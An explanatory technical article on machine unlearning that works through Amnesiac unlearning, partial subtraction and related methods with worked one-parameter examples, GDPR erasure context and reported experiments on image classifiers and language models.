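# Amnesiac unlearning and UNSIR: removing training data from a neural network by subtracting updates or injecting noise

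## What it means to undo training on part of the data

Machine unlearning is the removal of the influence of chosen training examples from a machine-learning model after training has ended. A developer may need it when a person withdraws consent to the use of their photographs, when some of the data turn out to be corrupt, or when the model has learned an unwanted ability. The most direct remedy is to train a new model without those data, but for a large network this can take nearly as much computation as the original training. Many researchers therefore look for ways to change the finished model with less computation. Some methods try to reverse part of the training, while others train the network further on noise that overwrites what it learned.

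### Training as a sum of updates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train a network to name the object in a photograph, a developer starts with random parameters, feeds in labelled photographs and scores the answers with a loss function, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The developer then uses calculus to find the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

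Computing the gradient over the whole data set for every step would be slow, so developers split the data into small random batches and take one step per batch. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training usually runs for many epochs. This procedure is mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In the form that Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, give it, with slightly different symbols, the rule for one step is

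$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; \hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ for the batch at that step, $L$ for the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Every step adds something to the parameters, so the finished network equals its starting point plus everything added since. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, wrote this out for a training run of $E$ epochs with $B$ batches each:

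$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \Delta_{e,b}$$

where $\Delta_{e,b}$ is the change that batch $b$ of epoch $e$ made. The equation is pure bookkeeping and holds for any training rule that moves in steps.

It also suggests that training can easily be reversed by subtracting updates. Suppose a network had a single parameter that started at 0.20, and four batches changed it by +0.30, −0.05, +0.12 and −0.02, so that it ended at 0.55. If the third batch held the unwanted data, subtracting its 0.12 leaves 0.43 and keeps the other three changes. Each image also contributes to few updates. If 50,000 images are split into batches of 128, an epoch has 391 updates, and each image is used in only one. But as Graves and colleagues point out, training without the third batch might not have ended at 0.43, because the fourth update depended on where the third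 had left the parameter.

### What stays behind when the records go

The sum also explains why deleting the stored data does not undo the training. After a batch has changed the parameters, the network answers new queries from the parameters alone, and erasing a photograph from the developer's disk does not alter them. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, gives the example of a face-recognition system in which deleting a user's stored records leaves in place whatever the system learned from that user's face.

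Outsiders can sometimes recover this residue. Graves and colleagues consider two attacks. In model inversion, the attacker starts from a blank or noisy image and adjusts it step by step until the network classifies it as a member of the target class, which can reveal what that class looks like. In membership inference, the attacker guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Graves and colleagues also tried deleting the records and continuing to train without them, hoping the network would lose the old information. Even a large amount of this training did not stop the leaks.

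Erasing personal data can be a legal duty. *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the law, lists six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and scientific research. The right is one of the data-protection rights that people exercise most often, according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), for which 764 organisations answered questions from 32 authorities. Many of those organisations had trouble with tasks far simpler than removing data from a neural network,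 such as deleting it from back-up copies.

How far the right to erasure applies to a trained network is less settled. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reproduce them, and that authorities must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. If a developer processed data unlawfully, the people concerned can request deletion under Article 17. An authority may also order the developer to erase part of the data set, all of it, or the model itself, and may consider remedies such as retraining when deciding whether such an order is proportionate. The EDPB judges anonymity by whether anyone could, with reasonably likely means, extract personal data from the model. Most unlearning research uses a somewhat different test, which is whether the model matches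 one that was never trained on the data.

The Board returned to memorisation in July 2026, in the draft EDPB *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), where it warned that a model which memorises and reproduces its training data adds to the risks for the people in those data. In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs interprets the draft as an acknowledgement that nobody can at present really delete personal data from a trained model. The firm objects to counting output filters as a remedy because they keep the data out of the model's outputs but leave them in the weights. This is one firm's interpretation of a draft, and the EDPB took comments on it until 30 October 2026.

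Developers also have reasons other than privacy to undo training. An attacker may have poisoned the data by planting examples that teach the network a harmful response, such as misreading any image that carries a certain mark. A developer who finds these examples after training would want to remove their effect without losing the rest of what the network learned. With large language models, the target is often an ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. No list of training examples corresponds exactly to that ability, so the developer has to choose texts to represent it.

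### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the data to be forgotten, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should survive. The original model was trained on both. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers judge unlearning against this retrained model because the forget set cannot have influenced it. *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) calls it the oracle.

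Retraining on the retain set can produce different models, because the random starting parameters and the order of the batches differ from run to run. Even with both fixed, rounding in the hardware can lead to slightly different weights. Thudi and colleagues therefore define an unlearning procedure as exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on the retain set.

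The distributions being compared can be of the models' weights or only of their outputs. If the weight distributions match, the output distributions must match too, but the reverse does not hold. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Two models can also give similar outputs while one still carries traces of the forget set in its inner layers. For this reason, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues warn that comparing losses alone may make an unlearning method look better than it is.

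Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness. One formal version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires

$$P(\text{unlearned} \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(\text{retrained} \in S) + \delta$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Setting both numbers to zero brings back exact unlearning. Estimating whole distributions means training many models, so in practice researchers often fall back on comparing single ones. They may take the Euclidean distance between the weights of the unlearned and the retrained model, which Thudi and colleagues call the verification error, or they may compare accuracies. Both comparisons need a retrained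 model, the very thing that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. They suit experiments on small networks much better than they suit a company with a deletion request to answer.

SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training) allows exact unlearning without retraining on all the remaining data. It divides the data into separate portions, trains one network on each and combines their outputs. Deleting data then requires retraining only the networks that were trained on it. SISA has to be set up before training starts, and it can lower accuracy. In *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) used five portions and got a test accuracy of 83.82%, against 93.24% for one network trained on everything. Removing 1,000 images took 96.5% as long as a full retraining. Li and colleagues note that SISA saves time only while the number of deletions stays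 below about three times the number of portions, or about 15 in this case.

### Forgetting a class and forgetting examples

A forget set can take two main forms, and the choice between them affects how to interpret nearly every later result. Class forgetting removes every example of one or more classes. Example forgetting removes chosen examples but keeps others of the same class. One person's request to be forgotten requires class forgetting in a face-recognition system where each person is a class, but example forgetting in a system that sorts medical scans by disease, where that person's scans are a few among many.

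Li and colleagues retrained the same network for both cases. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their original model classified all its training images correctly.

| Forget set | Original model, forget set | Retrained model, forget set | Retrained model, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 images of one class | 100.00% | 0.00% | 84.15% |
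| 1,000 images from all classes | 100.00% | 90.10% | 92.93% |
| 1,000 of the 5,000 images of one class | 100.00% | 93.40% | 93.03% |

The zero in the first row is expected, because a network trained without any labelled aeroplanes never learns to predict that label. Its test accuracy drops mainly because a tenth of the test images still belong to the missing class, which caps the score at 90%. An overall accuracy of 84.15% means about 93.5% on the nine classes it learned, which is no worse than before.

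In the other two rows, the retrained model still classifies more than nine in ten of the forgotten images correctly. It learned what an aeroplane looks like from the photographs that stayed, so it recognises the deleted ones as it would any new aeroplane. Its accuracy on the forget set is therefore close to its test accuracy, and an unlearning method that drives this figure to zero is failing to match retraining. Li and colleagues used SSD, one of the methods in the comparison, to forget 1,000 images of one class. SSD dampens the parameters that matter most for the forget set. The resulting model scored 0% on those images, and its test accuracy fell to 82.37%. Its forget-set accuracy was 93.4 points away from the retrained model's, whereas the original model's was only 6.6 points away.

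Forgetting too much can also harm the privacy that unlearning is meant to protect. If a model fails on one person's photographs but succeeds on similar ones, an observer could infer which photographs somebody asked to have deleted.

Accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting in both cases. After example forgetting, the original and retrained models differ by only 6.6 or 9.9 points on the forget set, so a method that did nothing would look nearly right. After class forgetting, the gap is 100 points, but a developer could close it without changing what the network has learned, by removing the class from the list of permitted answers. Zero accuracy on the forgotten class is therefore only weak evidence that the information is gone, although it is necessary.

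### Three ways to avoid retraining

Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves and colleagues introduced, treats training as a sum of updates. The developer logs the updates during training and later subtracts those whose batches contained forget-set data. Gradient ascent needs no log. It reverses the sign of the training update on the forget set, which raises the loss on those examples. UNSIR, short for Unlearning by Selective Impair and Repair, briefly trains the network on synthetic noise built to overwrite a class, then on retained data to repair the damage. Writers sometimes call amnesiac unlearning and gradient ascent "gradient reversal", but that name also refers to an unrelated layer in domain-adversarial training. The layer flips the sign of gradients so that a network learns features that do not reveal which data set an input came from. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues have built an unlearning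 method around that layer too.

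## Subtracting logged updates: Amnesiac unlearning

Graves and colleagues recommend Amnesiac unlearning mainly for small requests, such as one person withdrawing a single record, when the developer wants to leave the rest of the network almost unchanged. The developer has to prepare for it before training, because nobody can recover the separate updates from the finished parameters.

### The log and the subtraction

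During training, the developer records which examples appeared in each batch and logs the batch's update. Each update contains one number for every parameter, so a full log takes about as much space as saving a copy of the network after every batch. Graves and colleagues suggest a smaller log for developers who expect deletion requests for only part of their data. For example, a hospital that trains a network on public scans and its own patients' scans could log only the batches that contain its patients' scans.

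When a request arrives, the developer uses the index to find every batch, in every epoch, that contained forget-set data, and subtracts the logged updates of those batches from the final parameters. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, express the rule as a formula equivalent to this one:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \sum_{(e,b) \in A} \Delta_{e,b}$$

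Here $A$ is the list of affected batches, where batch $b$ of epoch $e$ is affected if it contains at least one example from the forget set. The developer can subtract the updates without computing any gradients, and needs only the batch numbers of the forgotten examples, not the examples themselves. Afterwards the developer can delete the log entries too.

If the subtraction covers many batches, the network also gets worse at classifying the data it was supposed to keep. The developer then fine-tunes the network, which means training it briefly on the retain set. Graves and colleagues consider this unnecessary when the subtraction covers few batches.

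The rule removes a batch's update completely or not at all. In plain SGD, the update is an average over the examples in the batch. For a batch of $m$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_m$,

$$\Delta_{e,b} = -\frac{\eta}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla L(\theta; x_i)$$

and the log contains only the total. Take again the network with one parameter that ended at 0.55, whose third batch had added 0.12. Suppose that batch held four images, which contributed 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and that only the first of them is in the forget set. Taking out that image's contribution alone would leave 0.49. Amnesiac unlearning leaves 0.43, and three images that nobody asked to delete lose their contribution to that step. In a batch of 64 with one forgotten image, 63 others lose theirs. Logging each image's contribution separately would avoid this loss, but the log would be 64 times as large.

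Becker and Liebig point out that handling two requests one after the other gives the same parameters as handling them together. The order of subtractions does not matter, as long as the developer subtracts each logged update only once. If the developer fine-tunes the network between the requests, the parameters are no longer the same. The developer would also have to log the fine-tuning, since a later request may concern images used in it.

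### How many batches a request touches

The damage to the retain set depends on how many batches contain forgotten examples. Suppose there are $n$ training examples in random batches of $m$, and $k$ of the examples have to go. A batch escapes only if all $m$ of its examples lie outside the forget set, which has a probability of about $(1 - k/n)^m$. The share of batches that the developer must subtract in each epoch is therefore about

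$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^m$$

The formula also applies to class forgetting if the batches are random, because the members of the class are then scattered among them. For 50,000 training images it gives these shares:

| Images to delete | Share of the data | Share of batches, 64 images each | Share of batches, 128 images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.13% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
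| 50 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 47.4% | 72.4% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Forgetting one image does little damage, since the image sits in only one of the 782 batches in each epoch. Forgetting 500 images, or 1% of the data, affects nearly half of the batches of 64. Most of those batches contain just one or two of the images to be forgotten, so in every epoch about 23,000 images from the retain set lose their contribution too. At 5,000 images, almost every batch's update is subtracted, which returns the network nearly to its random starting parameters and erases what it learned about everything else along with the class.

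The developer can lower these shares by choosing which examples go into each batch. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023), a study of how unlearning affects fairness, suggests putting the examples most likely to be deleted into the same batches. If 500 such images filled their own batches, they would take up 8 of the 782, or about 1% instead of 47%. But the developer would need to guess before training who is likely to request deletion, and the batches would no longer be random samples of the data, which SGD normally relies on.

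The same study describes a log with one entry per batch, the sum of that batch's updates over all epochs. For a ten-epoch run, this log is a tenth of the size, but it works only if every batch keeps the same members throughout training, and developers usually reshuffle the data after each epoch. With reshuffling, deleting one image after ten epochs affects up to 630 other images, most of which lose one of their ten contributions. Fixed batches reduce that number to 63, but those images lose all ten contributions, so the developer in effect deletes them too.

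### Accuracy after subtraction

Graves and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers. They trained it on MNIST and CIFAR-100. MNIST has 60,000 small greyscale training images of handwritten digits and 10,000 test images, and CIFAR-100 has small colour photographs in 100 classes. They compared Amnesiac unlearning with random relabelling, which trains the network on wrong labels for the forget set, and with a baseline they call naive retraining.

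That name is misleading, because the baseline only continues to train the original model on the retain set. The experiments can show that subtraction is faster than waiting for a network to forget during this training. But they include no model retrained from scratch, so they cannot show that the result resembles a network trained without the data.

Subtraction was faster than continued training. After ten epochs of continued training on CIFAR-100, the network still had an accuracy of about 40% on the class it was supposed to forget. Subtraction immediately removed its ability to recognise the class. Accuracy on the other classes also dropped, but recovered after a little fine-tuning. The pattern was the same on MNIST, though accuracy on the other digits dropped only slightly.

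Graves and colleagues also measured test accuracy over all classes as they subtracted more batches, averaging over ten runs. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed up to 1% of the batches, but fell quickly beyond that. A small amount of fine-tuning could repair the drop. By the formula above, a 1% limit allows about eight random deletions from 50,000 images with batches of 64, and about four with batches of 128. Graves and colleagues therefore recommend subtraction for small requests and suggest that developers consider random relabelling for larger ones.

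The class-forgetting results are harder to reconcile with the formula. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 of the 50,000 training images, so it would appear in about 47% of random batches of 64. Graves and colleagues report removing about 6% of batches, but they do not give a batch size. Random batches would need to be only about six images each to produce that figure. With batches of 64, it could also result from logging only about one epoch in eight, or from batches that partly grouped the class's images together. If only some epochs were logged, most of what the class had contributed stayed in the parameters.

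The MNIST result raises a similar question, because images of one digit make up about a tenth of the data and must appear in at least a tenth of the batches, however the developer arranges them. With random batches of 64, they would appear in 99.9% of the batches. Subtracting the updates from that many batches would have left the network almost untrained, yet accuracy on the other digits only dipped. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a developer logs all of training and deletes a class that is spread across ordinary random batches.

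Becker and Liebig ran a test in which the share of batches is easier to work out. They trained a network with five fully connected layers on 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per digit, for 50 epochs in batches of 32. They repeated this with 20 random starting points, subtracted the logged updates for different numbers of images of the digit 3, and did no fine-tuning. They did the same with 1,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using 200 epochs and batches of 64.

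On MNIST, the original models classified all their training images correctly. Deleting a single image reduced average accuracy on the retain set to 60%, and deleting ten reduced it to 19%. On CIFAR-10, deleting one image reduced retain-set accuracy from 56% to 11%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. Models retrained from scratch without the one image showed no such loss on either data set.

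These numbers look much worse than those of Graves and colleagues, but the small data sets explain much of the difference. With only 1,000 images, each epoch has 32 batches on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10, so each image contributes to about 3% of all updates on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10. Both are well above the 1% at which Graves and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall. When the data set is small, deleting even one image can therefore mean subtracting a large share of the updates.

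Subtraction can also differ from retraining in how the model classifies the deleted image itself. The retrained MNIST models classified it correctly in all 20 runs, because they had learned the digit from the 99 images that remained. After subtraction, the models classified it correctly in only half of the runs. When Becker and Liebig deleted ten or more images, the subtracted models got all of them wrong. The retrained models still recognised all of the deleted images when ten were removed, and 89% of them when half of the class was removed.

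Becker and Liebig also used a score based on the gradients of the forget set to estimate how much information a model exposes about that set. For retrained models, the score fell as they deleted more of the class. For Amnesiac unlearning, it rose with the number of deletions and approached the untrained network's score. They conclude that subtraction moves the parameters towards their initial values rather than towards those of the retrained model. A network can therefore have low accuracy on the forget set simply because it has lost most of what it learned in training.

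### What inverted images still show

Since accuracy alone is weak evidence of forgetting, Graves and colleagues also ran model inversion attacks on their MNIST models, targeting the digit 3. They started each attack from slightly different noise and cleaned up the image every 500 to 1,000 steps. They found no good measure of how recognisable the results were, so they ran several attacks on each model, picked the images that looked most like a 3 and judged them by eye.

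The attack on the original model produced a recognisable 3, which was still somewhat recognisable after ten epochs of continued training without the 3s. After subtraction, the images were dark and jumbled but still hinted at the digit's general shape. Graves and colleagues then trained the network further on the other nine digits, and after five to ten epochs the images were almost unrecognisable. Random relabelling had made the attack useless almost immediately. In a separate test on individual CIFAR-100 images, membership inference stopped detecting the deleted images straight after subtraction.

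The remaining shape could have several causes. Updates from batches without any 3s were still computed on parameters that earlier 3s had changed, so subtracting the logged updates may not remove all of the digit's influence. Some updates may also have been missing from the log. The shape may also have come from other digits, since a 3 shares curves with an 8 and a 5. Attacking a model trained from scratch without any 3s would help to separate these explanations, but Graves and colleagues had no such model. They warn that a failed attack doesn't guarantee the information is gone, because none of their tests measures how much remains.

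Their attacker also has full access to the current model but no copy of any earlier version. This assumption is especially important for Amnesiac unlearning. If a company publishes a network, subtracts some updates and publishes the result, anyone who has both versions can compute the difference. Without fine-tuning, that difference is exactly the sum of the updates the company meant to erase, all of which came from batches with forget-set data.

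### Subtracting only part of each update

A more recent variant tries to limit the damage by leaving most of each update in place. Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, call it partial amnesiac unlearning. The network trains as usual, with complete updates. Before saving an update to the log, however, the developer sets many of its entries to zero. For layer $l$ of the network, the logged part is

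$$\tilde{\Delta}_{l,e,b} = P_l \odot \Delta_{l,e,b}$$

where $P_l$ is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as the layer, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. The unlearning step then subtracts these thinned-out updates instead of the full ones. A mask of ones everywhere gives back ordinary Amnesiac unlearning.

The share of zeros differs from layer to layer. The first layers of an image classifier tend to detect general features that many classes share, while the last layers combine them into decisions about particular classes. Gogineni and Nadimi therefore discard most of the update in the first layers, for example 90%, and only 40% to 50% in the last ones. In a layer with 1,000 weights, discarding 90% of the update means that subtracting one batch's update changes only 100 weights.

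Gogineni and Nadimi compared three ways of choosing the entries to discard. Choosing them at random within each layer preserved the most accuracy. Discarding the smallest entries of each layer did worse. They attribute this to the log then containing the largest changes, because subtracting those also removes features that the retained classes need. Discarding a fixed share of the smallest entries across the whole network also did worse, since some layers could have nearly complete updates in the log.

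In the main experiments, they removed one class from each of four data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and OrganAMNIST (scans of 11 body organs). They trained 12 combinations of network and data set. The runs they describe in detail used eight epochs and batches of 128. All unlearned models scored zero on the forgotten class, and neither version of subtraction included fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on the retained classes for six of the combinations.

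| Data set and network | Retrained from scratch | Full subtraction | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 97.80% | 65.89% | 97.11% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 77.18% | 16.77% | 75.46% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.61% | 13.64% | 73.72% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.23% | 17.24% | 89.57% |
| OrganAMNIST, AlexNet | 87.71% | 40.73% | 81.30% |
| OrganAMNIST, ViT-Large | 86.77% | 15.15% | 85.00% |

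Partial subtraction came within four percentage points of retraining in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was AlexNet on the organ scans, at 6.4 points. Partial subtraction also beat SISA with eight portions in 11 of the 12. The thinner log took 75% less space on average.

Full subtraction damaged the retained classes very unevenly. On MNIST, a simple two-layer network that had unlearned the threes still recognised 99.60% of the nines but only 0.38% of the sevens. A nine-layer ResNet recognised 98.44% of the sevens but only 0.09% of the nines. With partial subtraction, all four figures were above 90%, but some classes still did poorly. The ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 reached only 44.70% on one retained class, compared with 60.80% when the same network was unlearned by random relabelling.

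Gogineni and Nadimi do not explain how they formed their batches. If the batches were random, practically all of them would have contained the forgotten class, and full subtraction would have returned every network to its untrained state. The 65.89% accuracy on MNIST shows that this did not happen, since an untrained network gets only about a tenth of the digits right. The comparison between full and partial subtraction may still be fair, but a developer cannot learn from it what share of the training full subtraction removed.

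There is also less evidence on forgetting than on retained accuracy. Gogineni and Nadimi looked for the smallest subtraction that stops the network from naming the forgotten class, increasing the share of discarded entries as far as they could while accuracy on that class stayed at zero. When 90% of a layer's entries are discarded using random masks drawn for each batch, a weight in that layer keeps on average nine-tenths of the changes from the affected batches, including those that the forgotten images caused. Although Gogineni and Nadimi call membership inference a key performance indicator in their introduction, for partial subtraction they report only accuracy and heat maps of the image regions that the network uses to recognise retained classes. Their experiments leave open whether an attacker could still find the forgotten class in the large part of each update that the method never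 subtracts.

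## Why subtraction does not lead back to the retrained model

Amnesiac unlearning subtracts only the updates from batches that contained the data to be forgotten. As Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues note in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), those data also influence later updates indirectly, and subtraction leaves that influence in place. The resulting error can be large.

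### An example with one parameter

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, which is trained to be close to the values in its training data. The loss on a value $a$ is $(w-a)^2/2$, so the gradient is $w-a$. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves $w$ halfway towards the current value. $w$ starts at 0 and is trained on the values 2, 10 and 2 in that order, and the developer later has to remove the influence of the 10.

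| Value | Original training | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.00, to 1.00 | +1.00, to 1.00 |
| 10 (forget) | +4.50, to 5.50 | no step |
| 2 | −1.75, to 3.75 | +0.50, to 1.50 |

The logged update for the 10 is 4.5, and subtracting it from the original model's 3.75 leaves −0.75. The retrained model is at 1.5, so subtraction takes the model from 2.25 too high to 2.25 too low, which is no closer to the target.

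The last step causes the overshoot. It moved $w$ halfway towards 2, which halved the effect of the 10 from 4.5 to 2.25, but subtraction still removes the full 4.5. The last update was −1.75, whereas without the 10 it would have been +0.50. The difference of −2.25 comes from the forgotten value but is logged under a value that the developer wants to keep.

More training makes subtraction less accurate. After one more step on the value 2, the original model is at 2.875 and the retrained one is at 1.75, a difference of 1.125. Subtracting 4.5 from the original model gives −1.625, which is 3.375 below the retrained model. The additional training reduces the influence of the 10 on the original model, but the logged update stays the same size, so subtracting it removes too much.

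Later steps can shrink or enlarge an old change. Each step multiplies it by $1-\eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameter moves. In the example, $h$ is 1 and the factor is 0.5. Where the loss surface of a neural network curves downwards, $h$ is negative and the factor is above 1, so the change grows and subtraction removes too little. With millions of parameters, the change can also shift direction, and rescaling the logged update cannot correct for that.

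In the example, the right amount to subtract is 2.25, which is how much the 10 changed the finished model. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) calls this quantity the SGD-influence of a training example and proposes a way to estimate it. The paper uses the estimate to find training examples that lower a model's accuracy, but an unlearning method would need the same quantity.

### Separating the easy part from the hard part

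Thudi and colleagues worked out what a training example contributes to the final parameters in general. They used a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of batch $i$ at the starting parameters $\theta_0$, and $H_i$ the Hessian of the same batch at $\theta_0$. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move. After $t$ steps,

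$$\theta_t \approx \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} g_i + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

$$f(i) = -\eta H_i \left( -\eta \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j + \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} f(j) \right), \qquad f(0)=0$$

The bracket in the definition of $f(i)$ is how far the parameters have moved before step $i$. Multiplying it by the Hessian gives the resulting change in the gradient. The terms $f(i)$ therefore contain all the interactions between batches, and each depends on all the steps before it.

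In the example, the gradients at the starting point are −2, −10 and −2, so the gradient sum contributes +7. The interaction terms are −0.5 and −2.75, which gives the correct total of 3.75. The expansion is exact because the loss is quadratic. The forgotten value accounts for +5 of the gradient sum and −2.75 of the interactions, so its true influence is 2.25.

A developer can easily remove an example from the gradient sum, where the order of the data is irrelevant. Thudi and colleagues call this single-gradient unlearning. For an example $x^*$ used in $E$ epochs with batches of $m$, the developer computes one gradient at the starting parameters and adds it back:

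$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta E}{m} \nabla L(\theta_0; x^*)$$

This approach needs only the starting parameters and the example, not a log. Removing the interactions as well would take about one Hessian calculation per training step, and each requires at least as much computation as a gradient. With batches of one, that takes as much computation as retraining. Larger batches reduce the computation relative to retraining, but Thudi and colleagues consider it too much for long training runs and leave the interactions in place.

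The size of the remaining error depends on when the forgotten data appeared in training. The next table reorders the three values from the example. Retraining gives 1.50 in every case.

| Order of the data | Original model | Logged update subtracted | Single-gradient unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2 | 2.75 | −2.25 | −2.25 |
| 2, 10, 2 | 3.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| 2, 2, 10 | 5.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

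Subtracting the logged update recovers the retrained model exactly only when the 10 was the last training example, because then no later update depended on it. Single-gradient unlearning doesn't recover the retrained model even then, because it uses the gradient at 0, although the model was at 1.5 when it trained on the 10.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a related result for gradient ascent. They studied linear regression with more parameters than data points and trained two models on the same two data sets in opposite orders. When both models then unlearn by gradient ascent on the same forget set, their predictions move apart exponentially with the number of steps, so at most one can stay close to a given retrained model.

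Yu and colleagues saw the same dependence on order in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each base model on four data sets in sequence, varied the position of the one to be forgotten from first to last, and then unlearned it for one epoch. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted answers by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. They did not measure which model ended closer to a retrained one. Their theorem does not cover methods that use the retain set or prepare for unlearning during training, so it does not rule out Amnesiac unlearning, whose log contains some information about the order.

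### Measuring the distance to the retrained model

In the original example, the verification error (the distance to the retrained parameters) is 2.25 for Amnesiac unlearning and 2.75 for single-gradient unlearning. Computing this error requires a retrained model, so Thudi and colleagues looked for a substitute that a developer can compute without one.

They started from the interaction terms and kept only the largest part, which is proportional to $\eta^2$. They assumed that the parameters move from start to finish at a steady pace, and replaced each Hessian by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any vector. The result is the unlearning error:

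$$e = \eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0 \rVert}{t} \cdot \sigma_{\text{avg}} \cdot \frac{t^2 - t}{2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of those largest singular values over training. The error rises with the learning rate, the number of steps, the curvature and the distance travelled. If the loss had no curvature, or training lasted one step, $e$ would be zero. The formula contains nothing about the forgotten example, so $e$ describes how hard a training run is to undo in general, and a developer can compute it before any request arrives.

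To test the substitute, Thudi and colleagues took a partly trained network, trained it further, and then tried to unlearn the first batch of that further training. They compared the result with a network that had skipped the batch. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.93 when they began with an untrained network and 0.97 after 80 epochs of prior training. Each figure comes from following a single run over time, and both errors grow as training goes on, so a high correlation is not very surprising.

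A comparison of 160 training set-ups is better evidence, because the networks, batch sizes and amounts of training also varied. The correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. With Amnesiac unlearning in place of the single gradient, it was 0.91 and 0.81 over 104 set-ups. A developer can therefore use the unlearning error to help choose a training set-up that will be easier to undo, but not to read off the distance from the retrained model. In one experiment, an unlearning error of 85.10 occurred with a verification error of 4.35.

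The formula also suggests how to make later unlearning easier. Training for fewer steps lowers $e$ almost in proportion, but costs accuracy. Penalising large weights did not help consistently, since small weights can still be far from where they started. Thudi and colleagues instead added a penalty on the standard deviation of the network's outputs for each example. This discourages very confident answers, which the network can only reach by moving its parameters a long way. They call the combined objective the standard deviation loss, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 it had these effects:

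| Network | $\gamma$ | Unlearning error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0 | 132.49 | 77.11% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 98.30 | 73.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 11.50 | 34.74% |
| VGG-19 | 0 | 141.73 | 77.69% |
| VGG-19 | 5 | 113.27 | 77.16% |
| VGG-19 | 20 | 27.94 | 31.18% |

A moderate penalty lowered the verification error by a fifth to a quarter, but penalties strong enough to lower it much further ruined the classifier. The trade-off was much better for DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model that Thudi and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. Its verification error fell from 4.35 to 0.57 while accuracy stayed at about 92%. They do not explain the difference, but a pre-trained model's weights may need to change less to learn a new task.

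A small verification error does not guarantee a low membership inference score. An outsider also cannot confirm a deletion by inspecting the parameters. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training with and without a given example can lead to identical parameters. They propose that a company give users a cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure, though this would not show how well the procedure works.

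### What momentum and Adam add

Thudi and colleagues analysed plain SGD with a constant learning rate. In their experiments they switched off momentum, Adam, learning-rate schedules and data augmentation. With those features, the ResNet-18 code they started from reaches 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% in the table. Most developers would not accept that drop in accuracy, so how these optimisers work matters for unlearning in practice.

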